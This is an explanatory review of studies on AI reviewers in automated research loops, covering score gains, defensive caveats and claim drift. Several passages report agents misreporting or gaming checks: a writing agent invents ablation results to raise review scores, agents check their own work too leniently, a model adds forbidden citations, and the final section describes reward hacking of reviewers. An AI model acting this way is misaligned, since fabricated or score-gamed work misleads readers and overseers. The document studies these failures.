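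In that comparison, the judge agreed with the experts on all 41 points about whether a paper had achieved its assigned goal. It agreed 83% of the time on major weaknesses that the experts raised and that the conditions covered. For criticisms of scientific quality and impact, agreement fell to 64%. An AI reviewer with access to the records and a list of specific conditions can therefore be quite reliable, but it is less reliable when judging the quality and impact of the work.

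Lee and colleagues relaunched each agent up to five times to review its submission and continue working. They then read the records of 64 attempts and found that in 58, the agent had checked its own work too leniently.

In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of model at two settings, but the program that launched the experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, and copied its list of experiments from the launch program. The check marked all 41 experiments as complete, although four from the original plan had never started. The agent kept trusting this result in its later reviews. A separate reviewer agent with access to every file could have made the same mistake if it had relied on the author's check instead of comparing the results with the original plan.

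## Does repeated review improve the research itself?

When an author agent revises a draft, it can improve the study by running a missing experiment, correcting a faulty analysis or withdrawing an unsupported claim. It can also explain the same work more clearly or add a caveat, which may improve the paper but doesn't change the study. A reviewer's score can rise in either case, so the score alone can't show whether repeated review improves the research.

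### Economics papers written by HLER

In *HLER*, a person chooses the research question and decides whether to publish the result, and agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 do most of the rest. The reviewer agent can ask for new analyses as well as new text. The developers ran the system 14 times on three datasets: a Chinese health and nutrition survey, historical Chinese population records and the UK Biobank. Twelve runs produced a complete paper, most of them after two or three rounds. The reviewer's average scores, out of 10, were:

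| | First draft | Second draft | Final draft | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.3 | 5.8 | 6.4 | +2.1 |
| Identification of cause and effect | 4.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | +1.4 |
| Data quality | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.1 | +0.7 |
| Policy relevance | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.8 | +0.7 |
| Novelty | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.5 | +0.3 |
| Overall | 4.8 | 5.9 | 6.3 | +1.5 |

Some of the gain probably reflects better research. In 10 of the 12 runs, the reviewer asked in the first review for more robustness checks, which repeat an analysis under different assumptions, and the system could run them. But the data quality score also rose, even though the revision loop only reruns the analysis and rewrites the paper. In seven runs, the reviewer asked in the first review for better descriptions of the variables, so it may have scored the same data higher because the paper described it better.

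The overall score rose more than the average of the other five scores. The two were equal in the first draft, but in the final draft the overall score was 6.3 and the average was 5.9. Only clarity scored higher than 6.3, so the reviewer's overall opinion may have depended heavily on how well the paper read.

In one run, the agents studied whether education reduces the occupational gender gap among rural Chinese women. Their main analysis compared the same people at different times, which is a weak way to study education because most adults' schooling no longer changes. The reviewer objected that cause and effect might be reversed, and asked for further analyses and a clearer account of the method's assumptions. Over three rounds, the paper grew from 5,563 to 7,282 words and its identification score rose from 3.2 to 5.8. The agents ran additional analyses, but *HLER* does not report the results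 or whether the paper's answer changed.

Human authors also credit AI feedback with clearer papers more often than with corrected research. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports that 87.3% of participants in the STOC and ICML trials of Google's Paper Assistant Tool said the feedback made their paper clearer. Far fewer said it had found a serious error in their theory.

The HLER paper acknowledges that its evaluation is circular, because the same model wrote and scored the papers. It suggests having people or a different model judge the results.

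### AppliedScientist

Vats and colleagues ran a more demanding test with their system, AppliedScientist. They started with 30 ICLR submissions, 25 rejected and five borderline acceptances, all with public code that could run on a single graphics processor. In each of five rounds, the author agent could search the literature, change the code, run experiments and rewrite the paper. The reviewer, which had no memory of earlier rounds, saw only the current manuscript. The five rounds took about nine hours and cost about $65 per paper.

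The author agent worked under three conditions:

- **Human reviews first:** It used the conference's written reviews in the first round and AI reviews after that.
- **AI reviews throughout:** It used AI reviews in all five rounds.
- **Self-revision:** It received the same prompt in every round, which told it to criticise its own manuscript and list the improvements it would make.

When the loop started with human reviews, the mean score from its own reviewer rose from 5.37 for the original papers to 6.53 for the best revision of each. The number of papers scoring at least 6 rose from 12 of 30 to all 30. Using AI reviews throughout led to nearly the same final score, so starting with human reviews gave little lasting advantage. Self-revision improved the scores much less.

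The comparison with self-revision suggests that outside criticism helps, but it wasn't entirely fair. The AI reviewer that guided the revisions also scored them. In the first two conditions, the author agent saw that reviewer's comments and its score for the previous draft. The same reviewer scored the self-revised drafts, but the agent never saw its comments, so those drafts could have scored lower even if they were equally good.

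The gain of 1.16 points also depends on choosing each paper's best revision. Vats and colleagues list every score for ten randomly selected papers, from which these averages can be calculated:

| Draft | Average score (10 papers) |
|---|---|
| Original | 5.3 |
| Round 1 | 5.0 |
| Round 2 | 5.1 |
| Round 3 | 5.8 |
| Round 4 | 5.7 |
| Round 5 | 5.8 |
| Best revision of each paper | 6.6 |

By the last round, the average score had risen by 0.5 points, less than half of the 1.3 points that the best revisions gained. Five of the ten papers finished with a higher score than they started with, four with the same score and one with a lower score.

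Choosing the highest of several scores produces a gain even if nothing improves. If a reviewer scores five equally good drafts and its scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will average about 1.16 points above the drafts' true level, which happens to equal the reported gain. Vats and colleagues don't report how much their reviewer's scores vary on an unchanged paper, so the share of the gain that comes from luck is unknown. But the average score also rose between the early and late rounds, which this kind of luck can't explain, so some of the improvement probably isn't luck.

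### Weaknesses that revision fixed

Vats and colleagues also counted how many weaknesses of each kind the author agent resolved. It resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution (85.3%), such as missing comparisons, thin evidence or unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea itself (11.1%), such as a lack of novelty or significance.

They don't say who decided that a weakness was resolved. If a weakness counted as resolved when later reviews stopped mentioning it, some may have gone unmentioned by chance, because a reviewer with no memory doesn't check whether the author agent fixed earlier faults. Fixing many faults also didn't guarantee a better score. The agent resolved eight of ten execution weaknesses in one paper on graph learning, but the paper scored 5 both before the first round and after the last.

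The low figure for ideas is partly due to the rules of the test, which required the author agent to keep the paper's central contribution and record a criticism as unresolved if addressing it would mean replacing that contribution. Most of the remaining objections seem to have had a real basis. Vats and colleagues examined 17 objections left in the final reviews. Fourteen cited earlier work, and all 23 of the cited papers existed and were relevant. In two cases, though, the earlier work was a preprint of the same paper, which doesn't show that the idea was old.

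This limit matters because many papers are rejected because of their ideas. When Gemini 3.1 Pro classified the criticisms of 500 rejected ICLR papers, it attributed 48% of the rejections to execution, 35% to the idea and 17% to both. If that is right, a loop that can fix only execution could rescue at most about half of them.

Within that limit, revision can improve the study itself. Vats and colleagues reproduce a review of what appears to be a revised draft about backdoor attacks, which make an image model fail when its input contains a hidden trigger. The trigger covers a tenth of the image, so it worsens even an untampered model's output. The earlier evaluation had mixed this harm with the effect of the attack, and the new draft separated them. In one test, a standard measure of image quality fell by 76.4%, of which 30.4 percentage points came from covering the image and 46.0 from the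 attack. Separating the two makes the result more accurate, whatever the paper's score. But the reviewer also criticised the draft for testing its new defence on only 15 examples.

### What a held-out reviewer can prove

An author agent may learn to raise its own reviewer's scores without making the paper better by other reviewers' standards, for example by adding a type of comparison that its reviewer scores highly. To check for this, Vats and colleagues also scored drafts with a held-out reviewer, the public Stanford Reviewer, whose comments the author agent never saw. They used it only in the condition that began with human reviews. Its mean score rose from 5.50 for the original papers to 6.15 for the best revisions. Of the ten papers with detailed results, seven scored higher after revision, two scored lower and one stayed the same.

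This is fairly good evidence that the gains do not depend on one reviewer's preferences. *AiraXiv* (2026), which describes a publishing platform with AI reviewers, lacks this check. It reports that resubmitted papers generally had higher median AI scores than first submissions and interprets this as better quality, but the same platform produced both the scores and the AI reviews that guided the revisions.

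Vats and colleagues conclude that the higher Stanford scores reflect real gains in paper quality. A second AI reviewer can't establish that, because the two reviewers may share preferences. Across several hundred ICLR papers, their scores correlated only moderately with the average human rating (0.57 for the loop's reviewer and 0.51 for the Stanford Reviewer). Vats and colleagues report no human ratings of the revised papers.

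A held-out reviewer that reads only the manuscript also can't tell whether a new experiment took place. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in a system that extends existing machine-learning papers. When an AI reviewer asked for more ablation studies, which remove parts of a method to see which ones matter, the writing agent often invented them, and the review score rose. Telling the agent not to invent results was not enough. Giving it a detailed summary of the real experiments helped more, but the finished papers still described some experiments the system had never run.

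Access to the research records makes such faults much easier to find. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of automated research systems in which the auditor detected hidden faults with 53.7% accuracy from the manuscript alone and 81.5% with records of the work as well. A held-out reviewer with the code and logs would therefore provide stronger evidence than one with only the text. Experts who know the research question well can also judge whether the study was worth doing in that form.

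### The shadow evaluations

Such experts graded the two papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, who call their method *shadow evaluation*. Each research question came from an unpublished NeurIPS submission, so the agents could not find the answers online. The graders' teams had spent months on the same questions.

The goal of one project, Personas, was to find out whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The goal of the other, TabPFN, named after a model for data in tables, was to build a detector that warns when such a model has become less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the correct answers for that data.

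Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, 3,000 dollars of API credit and additional computing power for experiments. The agents could search the web and delegate work to subagents. For reviews, they had a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. They were also told to use the Stanford Reviewer, another free tool called the CMU Paper Reviewer, and Refine.ink. The verdicts were:

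| Reviewer | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The agents' own review subagent | Mostly "Weak Reject", never an acceptance |
| Stanford Reviewer | Recommended accepting early drafts |
| CMU Paper Reviewer and Refine.ink | Much less favourable than the Stanford Reviewer |
| Author of the original Personas paper | 2 out of 6 ("Reject") |
| Author of the original TabPFN paper | 1 out of 6 ("Strong Reject") |

Kirgis and colleagues report fifteen review rounds in one place and "dozens" in another. The subagent's verdicts were closer to the experts' than the Stanford Reviewer's, but both agents gave too much weight to the favourable reviews and cited them in their final reports. The Stanford Reviewer was also the held-out reviewer in Vats and colleagues' study, which is another reason not to treat its scores as proof of quality.

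The agents' last self-reviews raised many of the same faults as the human experts:

| Project | Human expert's criticism | Agent's final self-review |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The personality traits seem hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the test as easy as possible |
| Personas | Counting words typical of a trait may be a circular way to measure it | A fixed word list may measure the topic instead of the trait |
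| Personas | Dense, hedged writing hides what was done | A 40-line block of hedging argues with imaginary reviewers |
| Personas | Little justifies the size and coverage of the training data | Finding no harmful actions after training on a harmless tone is almost true by definition |
| TabPFN | A few failed attempts do not show that no method can work | The failure of six hand-designed statistics does not rule out an advantage |
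| TabPFN | The paper makes no original positive contribution | The paper largely confirms what people already expected |
| TabPFN | The validation is insufficient | Comparisons use the agent's own versions of rival methods instead of the released code |

Some of these matches are loose. For instance, the two criticisms of the Personas training data describe different problems. But the agents clearly had warnings about the faults that led the experts to reject the papers, including the hand-picked traits and the unjustified conclusion in the TabPFN paper.

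### What the agents did with the reviews

The reviews did improve some of the research. After the Personas draft scored 3 out of 10 in its first review, the agent ran the stronger experiments the reviewer had asked for. It later compared its method with a rival that had the same training budget. The result overturned the paper's main claim, and dropping that claim made the paper more accurate. Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make the papers more convincing, and the TabPFN expert praised how honestly that paper described its limitations.

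However, neither agent made substantial progress on its research question. When reviewers challenged the basic design, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats. After six failed attempts to build a detector, the TabPFN agent wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the required kind was possible. The self-review pointed out that the failures could not prove this, and the expert later called the same inference "a huge leap". The agent needed a new approach or a much stronger test, but it kept qualifying the same negative result.

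Both agents chose their direction long before the reviews could influence it. The Personas agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, and never fundamentally changed its plan afterwards.

Kirgis and colleagues identify five failure modes in the logs:

- **Poor judgment of the standard required:** The agents relied on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. Their self-reviews were also too lenient, and a clearer rejection might have persuaded them to change course.
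- **Uncreative responses to problems:** The experts thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and interesting. When those ideas failed, the agents did not find a better test or a new way to approach the question.
- **Failure to backtrack:** They reran individual experiments but never restarted the project. They could have given the question to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but they rarely used subagents in this way.
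- **Poor awareness of resources:** Both agents left more than half of their API credit unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection.
- **Instruction drift:** Over several days, they stopped following instructions on exploration, reviews and length. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

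Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about what caused the results. Some attribute them to a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into their early conclusions.

They repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding system. Whenever the agent stopped with time and money left, another instance of the model reviewed the paper and gave it comments. This agent found and used a dataset with real changes over time or place, whereas the earlier agent had relied mostly on artificial changes. But it spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, ran experiments that were too small to settle the question, and made no new contribution. The same problems appeared with a different model and a different agent setup.

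These results are tentative. The study covers only two questions, and the experts knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also required each agent to produce a paper, so an agent with no good answer could not simply report that it had failed. They did not run the projects without AI reviews, so they can't say how much the reviews improved the papers.

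The researchers' expectations could also have influenced the study in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Some of them had already argued that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely soon. The researchers say they want people who disagree to join future evaluations, which will test newer models.

### Finding a fault and acting on it

After a review finds faults, the author agent still has to recognise which ones matter most, choose suitable remedies and carry them out. In the shadow evaluations, the reviews listed the most serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents treated them as similarly important. A longer list of criticisms can therefore cover more real errors and still be less useful, unless some part of the review loop ranks them well.

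The agent's choice of remedy was also a problem. When a reviewer said that the Personas traits were hand-picked, the agent could have tested a set chosen on some principle, limited its claims to the traits it had tested, or added a caveat. David Africa, the expert who reviewed the Personas paper, suggested using an established model of personality to choose the traits. That would have produced new evidence, and the agent had enough money left to try it. A narrower claim or a caveat is the right response when better evidence can't be obtained, but neither makes a weak experiment stronger. Africa said the agent's ideas became narrower and duller each time it gave one up.

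*ARIES*, published in 2024, examined edits that GPT-4 made in response to reviewers' comments. The model often followed a comment's wording but missed its purpose, and its edits had less technical detail than human ones. Newer agents can run the experiments that a reviewer asks for, but they can still respond to a criticism without solving the underlying problem.

AppliedScientist may have done better because its task was easier. Each project began with a human-written paper and a working method, so the author agent did not have to find a new research direction. Its reviewer was also told to propose a specific, feasible improvement for each major weakness, such as an additional comparison. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to choose the data, the method and the claim themselves, and many of the criticisms concerned those choices.

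But this can't explain everything. Vats and colleagues define weak evidence as a fault of execution, the kind their system usually fixed, and the agents in the shadow evaluations had the resources to collect more evidence. The judges also differed, with AI reviewers scoring AppliedScientist's revisions while people who had worked on the same questions graded the shadow papers. If such experts compared AppliedScientist's original and revised papers without knowing which was which, the results would show how much of the difference comes from the judges.

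## What does repeated review do to claims and style?

An author agent that can't run another experiment, or doesn't try to, can still respond to criticism by changing the paper's claims. The agents in the shadow evaluations did this by adding caveats to the same weak studies. A caveat makes a paper more accurate when it identifies a real gap in the evidence, but one that only makes a claim harder to attack lengthens the paper without informing the reader.

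*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines defensive writing as narrowing or questioning a claim without support in the material the writer received, and tests two explanations for it. If models are correcting authors who claimed too much, they should weaken overstated claims and leave supported ones alone. If they are writing for an imagined critic, the effect should depend on whether the prompt mentions review.

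### How the study measured defensive writing

Liao and colleagues took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that were online before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so no chatbot had shaped the originals. Eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra, and four models from other developers revised each paragraph. The models received only the paragraph and a sentence on where in the paper it came from. In the standard prompt, the researchers told the models that the paper was going to a leading conference and asked for a revision that would hold up under peer review.

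Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then labelled every sentence without knowing who had written it. Three kinds of sentence counted as *ungrounded qualifications*:

- a statement that the results do not show something, such as "these gains do not by themselves establish that..."
- a doubt, such as a possible confounding factor, that the original paragraph does not raise
- a vague restriction of a claim to "the evaluated settings"

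The main measure is the number of these sentences per 100 words:

rate = 100 × ungrounded qualifications ÷ words

The original paragraphs averaged 128 words, so one such sentence in a paragraph of that length gives a rate of about 0.78.

DeepSeek also listed the authors' claims and recorded what each revision did to them. A revision *softens* a claim if it makes the claim more tentative or limits it to the settings tested. It *retracts* a claim if it says that the authors' version does not hold or has not been shown. A revision could also keep, strengthen or drop a claim.

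To check the labelling, the researchers planted 441 sentences of known types. DeepSeek recognised 97% of the planted qualifications and wrongly flagged 6% of the other sentences. An "ungrounded" caveat may still be correct, because a model that sees only one paragraph may add a caveat that the rest of the paper would justify.

### The model and the request

Older models barely changed how cautious the text was. The authors' paragraphs had 0.04 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, and every GPT model up to GPT-5.2 stayed at or below 0.10. The rate then rose to 0.29 for GPT-5.5 and 0.94 for GPT-6 Astra, while Claude Opus 5.5 was at 0.05. The later GPT models used more reasoning than the oldest ones, but so did GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so the reasoning setting alone can't explain the rise.

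GPT-6 Astra was also the only model that often contradicted the authors. It retracted 7.9% of their claims, while no other model retracted more than 1%. For example, one paper, whose authors developed ACML to help AI agents communicate, said that its results "imply that ACML is a general model". GPT-6 Astra's revision said that the findings "do not establish general applicability".

Liao and colleagues then varied the request. Each cell below shows the share of claims softened, followed by the share retracted.

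| Request | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish the paragraph | 9% / 0% | 9% / 0.2% | 3% / 0.2% |
| Maximise the chance of acceptance | 15% / 0.2% | 20% / 0.8% | 12% / 0.2% |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 29% / 0.2% | 33% / 6.0% | 15% / 0.2% |
| The same, with a warning that reviewers are harsh | 27% / 0% | 33% / 5.8% | 14% / 0.6% |
| Address the concerns a reviewer is likely to raise | 30% / 0.8% | 33% / 9.5% | 15% / 1.1% |

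When asked only to polish the text, none of the 12 models raised the level of ungrounded qualifications above that of the originals. The models added the most when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns, and even GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 added some. Asking them to maximise the chance of acceptance had a much smaller effect, although the stakes were the same. Anticipating specific criticism therefore seems to matter more than trying to get the paper accepted.

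A prompt can make a model write defensively even without mentioning review. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra for a "scientifically accurate" paragraph, it added 0.61 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, compared with 0.77 when they asked for one that would survive peer review. It retracted about as many claims with both prompts. Asking it to state each claim "as strongly as the evidence warrants" reduced the rate to 0.39 and halved the retractions. An author agent told to correct a draft may therefore write defensively even if it never sees a review, but the wording of the request can limit this.

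### Three rounds of review and revision

Those tests involved a single revision and no review. Liao and colleagues also ran a small review loop in which, three times, a model listed a paragraph's main weaknesses as a peer reviewer would, then revised the paragraph to address them. They told the model that new experiments were impossible and that it must not add new results, analyses or citations. Each model reviewed its own writing, so the test didn't measure the effect of a separate reviewer agent.

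In a control test, three of the models polished the paragraph three times without a review. Qualifications and retractions stayed near zero, so repeated rewriting alone did not cause the drift.

When given reviews, the GPT models retracted between 11 and 25% of the authors' claims after one round, compared with 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. For example, one paper said "this network has better stability properties", and a revision says "we therefore do not claim that the proposed formulation has better stability properties". The table shows what happened to the claims by the third round, and its last column shows what remains after subtracting the softened, retracted and dropped claims.

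| Model | Retracted after round 1 | Retracted after round 3 | Softened after round 3 | Dropped after round 3 | Kept or strengthened after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.8% | 10.2% | 28% | 27% | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.3% | 19.1% | 24% | 30% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.3% | 17.4% | 25% | 30% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.2% | 4.6% | 24% | 24% | 47% |

The drop in GPT-6 Astra's retraction rate after the first round was not a recovery, because the share of claims that had disappeared from its paragraphs rose from 8% to 30%. Liao and colleagues read 12 dropped claims from the later rounds. The model had replaced about a third of them with disclaimers. About half had disappeared as the paragraphs turned into definitions and statements of scope, because the reviews had asked for precision.

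Claude rarely contradicted the authors, but after three rounds fewer than half of their claims were still stated as strongly as before. It also added citations to work published after the paper, although the prompt forbade new citations.

The paragraphs grew to between two and three times their original length, which makes the rate of ungrounded qualifications per 100 words misleading. GPT-6 Astra's paragraphs averaged 4.6 ungrounded qualifications in 248 words after the first round and 5.2 in about 312 words after the third. The rate fell from about 1.9 to 1.7 per 100 words, which makes the writing look less defensive even though the average paragraph contained more qualifications.

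The test makes some of this increase inevitable. If the model's own review raises a doubt and the revision repeats it, the doubt counts as ungrounded because it did not come from the authors' paragraph. The models also could not add new evidence, so they could do little about many criticisms except weaken or drop the claim. The difference between Claude and the GPT models is more informative, because they all worked under the same rules.

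### Corrections and redundant caveats

Many of the changes to claims were justified. Two PhD students compared GPT-6 Astra's treatment of 58 claims with the full papers, without knowing which model or prompt had produced the text. The sample included all 46 claims that DeepSeek had marked as retracted when the prompt named a reviewer's concerns. Both students judged that 20 of the claims GPT-6 Astra had changed were overstated or contradicted by the paper, and that all 20 changes were warranted.

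Both students classified the same 18 changes as retractions. Eight concerned overstated or contradicted claims, eight concerned explanations of results, and none concerned a claim that both students thought the paper supported. They agreed that 13 were warranted and one was unnecessary.

One warranted retraction concerned a method for tracing which words influence a language model's output. The authors said the method was expected to do better on some datasets because those were simpler. GPT-6 Astra replied that the comparisons did not separate text length from other differences between the datasets, and the full paper had not separated them either.

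In another case, GPT-6 Astra wrongly dropped a conclusion that the evidence supported. A paper's readability scores confirmed that summaries in the journal *eLife* simplified their articles more than other summaries did, but the model wrote instead that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification".

The caveats were less useful. The students judged 60 ungrounded qualifications, 36 written by GPT-6 Astra and 12 each by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Both students considered 36 redundant, often because the original had already limited the claim. They agreed that 16 were warranted and three were wrong. Both explanations are therefore partly right, since the retractions mostly corrected the authors, but most of the added caveats gave a careful reader no new information.

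The students' check was small and covered only single revisions, so nobody checked whether the retractions in the three-round loop were warranted. The students also applied the label "retraction" less often than DeepSeek did, so the 11 to 25% figures may be too high. The sample contained few claims that GPT-6 Astra had left alone, so the check measured the precision of the model's corrections but can't show how many overstated claims it missed.

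### AI reviewers and human readers disagree

If reviewers saw through redundant caveats, a review loop would eventually remove them. In Liao and colleagues' tests, AI reviewers rewarded them. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored polished paragraphs and versions of the same paragraphs revised to address a reviewer's concerns. Four senior PhD students in computer science read both kinds of text too, although no reader saw two versions of one paragraph. These are the results for GPT-6 Astra's writing:

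| Measure | Polished | Revised for a reviewer's concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score from Claude Sonnet 5 (1–10) | 4.86 | 6.47 |
| Overall score from DeepSeek V4 Flash (1–10) | 6.76 | 7.58 |
| Clarity score from Claude Sonnet 5 (1–10) | 5.35 | 6.96 |
| Clarity score from DeepSeek V4 Flash (1–10) | 7.64 | 8.47 |
| Human rating of ease of reading (1–7) | 5.75 | 5.05 |
| Human rating of effort needed (1–7) | 2.55 | 3.60 |
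| Human rating of how certain the authors seem (1–5) | 4.35 | 3.38 |

Both AI reviewers found the defensive versions clearer, but the human readers found them harder to read. The human readers still answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions. They also rated the authors as less certain in the defensive versions. This is not always a drawback, because if a claim was overstated, readers should be less sure of it.

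The two versions differed in more than their caveats, so the researchers had Grok 4.7 delete only the ungrounded qualifications from 144 revised paragraphs and gave the shortened texts to the AI reviewers. The average overall score fell by 0.82 points and the soundness score by 1.12. In some reviews, the AI reviewers criticized the shortened texts for making broad claims or not discussing limitations. Lost content may explain part of the fall, because scores fell most where Grok had deleted the most words. But even where it removed less than 15% of the text, the overall score fell by 0.41.

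These results come from two AI reviewers judging isolated paragraphs and four people reading 20 of those paragraphs. The people never read the versions with the caveats deleted, so other changes in the revised text might have caused their difficulty.

### Does caution always raise an AI reviewer's score?

Two studies of whole papers found the opposite. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to rewrite 504 conference submissions in a confident and a cautious style without changing the scientific content. Six AI reviewers scored both versions. Depending on the reviewer, the confident version won between 1.3 and 7 times as often as the cautious one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 21.0% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the cautious one. When the researchers added hedges to the confident versions, all three models they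 tested gave lower scores.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, rewrote 120 papers in several ways and had five models review them. More cautious claims of novelty lowered the average score by 0.35 points on a ten-point scale, and a narrower framing of the paper's scope lowered it by 0.29. A stricter review prompt told the models to demand concrete evidence and not to reward presentation for its own sake. This prompt lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but did not consistently make the models less sensitive to the writing.

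These results may be compatible with Liao and colleagues', because the studies tested different kinds of caution. Macharla Vasu and colleagues' cautious versions used tentative words throughout the paper, with about 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words compared with 1.5 in the originals. In their example, "is challenging" becomes "appears challenging". Liao and colleagues' qualifications are often exact statements of what a result does not establish. They also showed their AI reviewers only one paragraph and told them to judge whether its claims matched the evidence in it. An AI reviewer might mark a paper down for sounding unsure and still give it credit for stating a limit. None of the three studies compared both kinds of caution in the same papers.

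Li, Wang and colleagues also tested whether a review helps when only the text can change. Each model rewrote a paper, reviewed the result and rewrote it again to address the review. The final scores were no better than after two rewrites without a review (0.04 points lower on average). Further rewriting brought smaller gains after the second pass. Outside reviews did raise scores more than self-revision in AppliedScientist, but its author agent could run new experiments in response.

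### When revision makes claims stronger

A different request can push the text towards overclaiming. Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026), in *Paper Pilot*, describe a writing system in which a person must approve each stage of a manuscript. They gave GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 three suitably cautious paragraphs and the data behind them, and asked for something "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". Each of the 45 revisions removed a hedge, added a superlative or promotional term, or included a number that the data did not support.

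GPT-4o mini removed 96 hedges and added 54 superlatives or similar terms in 30 revisions. GPT-5.2 removed 55 hedges in 15 revisions but added only two such terms.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the effect of the instruction is easy to see. The model softened 22% of the authors' claims when Liao and colleagues asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, but removed hedges when Jha and colleagues asked for a more compelling one. The instruction appears to determine whether claims become weaker or stronger, while the model influences how much the text changes and in what way. Under the peer-review prompt, for example, GPT-6 Astra softened about a third of the claims and Claude Opus 5.5 softened 15%.

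Jha and colleagues call their result preliminary. They invented the paragraphs and the data, and used only two models from one company. They counted changes with a script that compared words, so even removing a redundant hedge counted as drift.

The same revision can make a paper more cautious in some sentences and less accurate in others. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), models rewrote 60 papers using an AI review of each but no new experiments. They added hedging words such as "may" and "suggests" as well as emphatic ones such as "strong" and "robust", and the papers grew more alike. Some edits introduced interpretations with no basis in the results, yet the average AI review score rose by 0.45 points. Counting hedges alone would miss the added emphasis and the unfounded interpretations.

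Asking for smaller edits may not prevent changes in meaning. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave models human-written essays from 2021 with expert feedback and asked them to correct only the grammar. The edits still changed the meaning significantly, by a measure of text similarity. The models also tended to move different essays in the same direction, whereas human revisions were smaller and more varied. This is compatible with Liao and colleagues' finding that polishing adds no defensive caveats, because edits can change a text's meaning without making it more defensive.

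### Keeping claims fixed during revision

Paper Pilot tries to control drift with what Jha and colleagues call evidence-locked revision. The system links each claim to its evidence and labels it as a grounded fact, an inference, an assumption or a placeholder for missing information. A revision that changes a claim's status must also change its label, so a style edit can't turn an assumption into a fact unnoticed. The manuscript's owner approves the labels and makes the final decision.

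Jha and colleagues tested a shortened version of these rules as a prompt for the writing models, with no person approving the changes. Drift fell from 45 of 45 revisions to 28 of 45. The models added no superlatives but still removed 40 hedges.

Another model could compare the drafts, but it may miss a change that it would have caught if nothing else had changed. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) planted one change in each of 80 short passages, such as turning "roughly 1.5 percent" into "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models then judged whether the new passage kept the original's meaning. In one version, only the planted change was new. In another, a model had also reworded everything around the altered sentence.

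| Judge | Changed passages approved, other text unchanged | Approved after rewording | Approved after rewording, with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

In one case, DeepSeek rejected a change from "often" to "always" when the rest of the passage was intact. When the rest was also reworded, it noticed the change but called it minor and approved it. Review loops routinely create this second, harder case, because an author agent tends to rewrite the text around a claim as well as the claim itself.

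The checklist told the judge to look at every factual claim, qualification and statement of frequency, scope or cause, and it greatly reduced false approvals for all four models. Liao and colleagues also used DeepSeek V4 Flash to follow claims through revisions, but gave it a numbered list of the claims and asked for a verdict on each, which probably prevented much of this problem.

A checklist may also make a judge too strict. The acceptable edits in Kaliutau's test only added a heading, so the results don't show how often a judge with a checklist would reject a full rewrite that preserved the meaning. Some changed claims are also corrections, and a check that required the author's original wording would have blocked the 20 corrections that both of Liao and colleagues' annotators considered warranted.

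## How does review quality degrade?

A review helps a loop only if it tracks the quality of the paper. Review quality *degrades* when scores and criticisms come to depend less on the research and more on something else, such as the wording of the draft or another reviewer's opinion. Leniency is a different problem, because a reviewer that scores every draft two points too high still ranks better drafts above worse ones, and a builder can correct for this by raising the pass mark. Changing the pass mark won't help if a reviewer prefers a reworded draft to the original when the results are the same.

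Review quality can degrade in at least four ways. An author agent can learn what its reviewer rewards and raise its scores without improving the research. Reviewers can stop mentioning serious faults and list only minor ones. They can also repeat the paper's own claims or one another's verdicts. In a long run, agents can skip reviews or lose track of their instructions.

### Rising scores without better research

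When review quality degrades, the loop's own reviewer usually reports steady progress while outside readers see little or none. This can happen without the author agent intending it, because the agent sees each score and its comments and may repeat the kinds of edit that seem to have raised the score. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a system raises a measure of success without achieving what the measure stands for.

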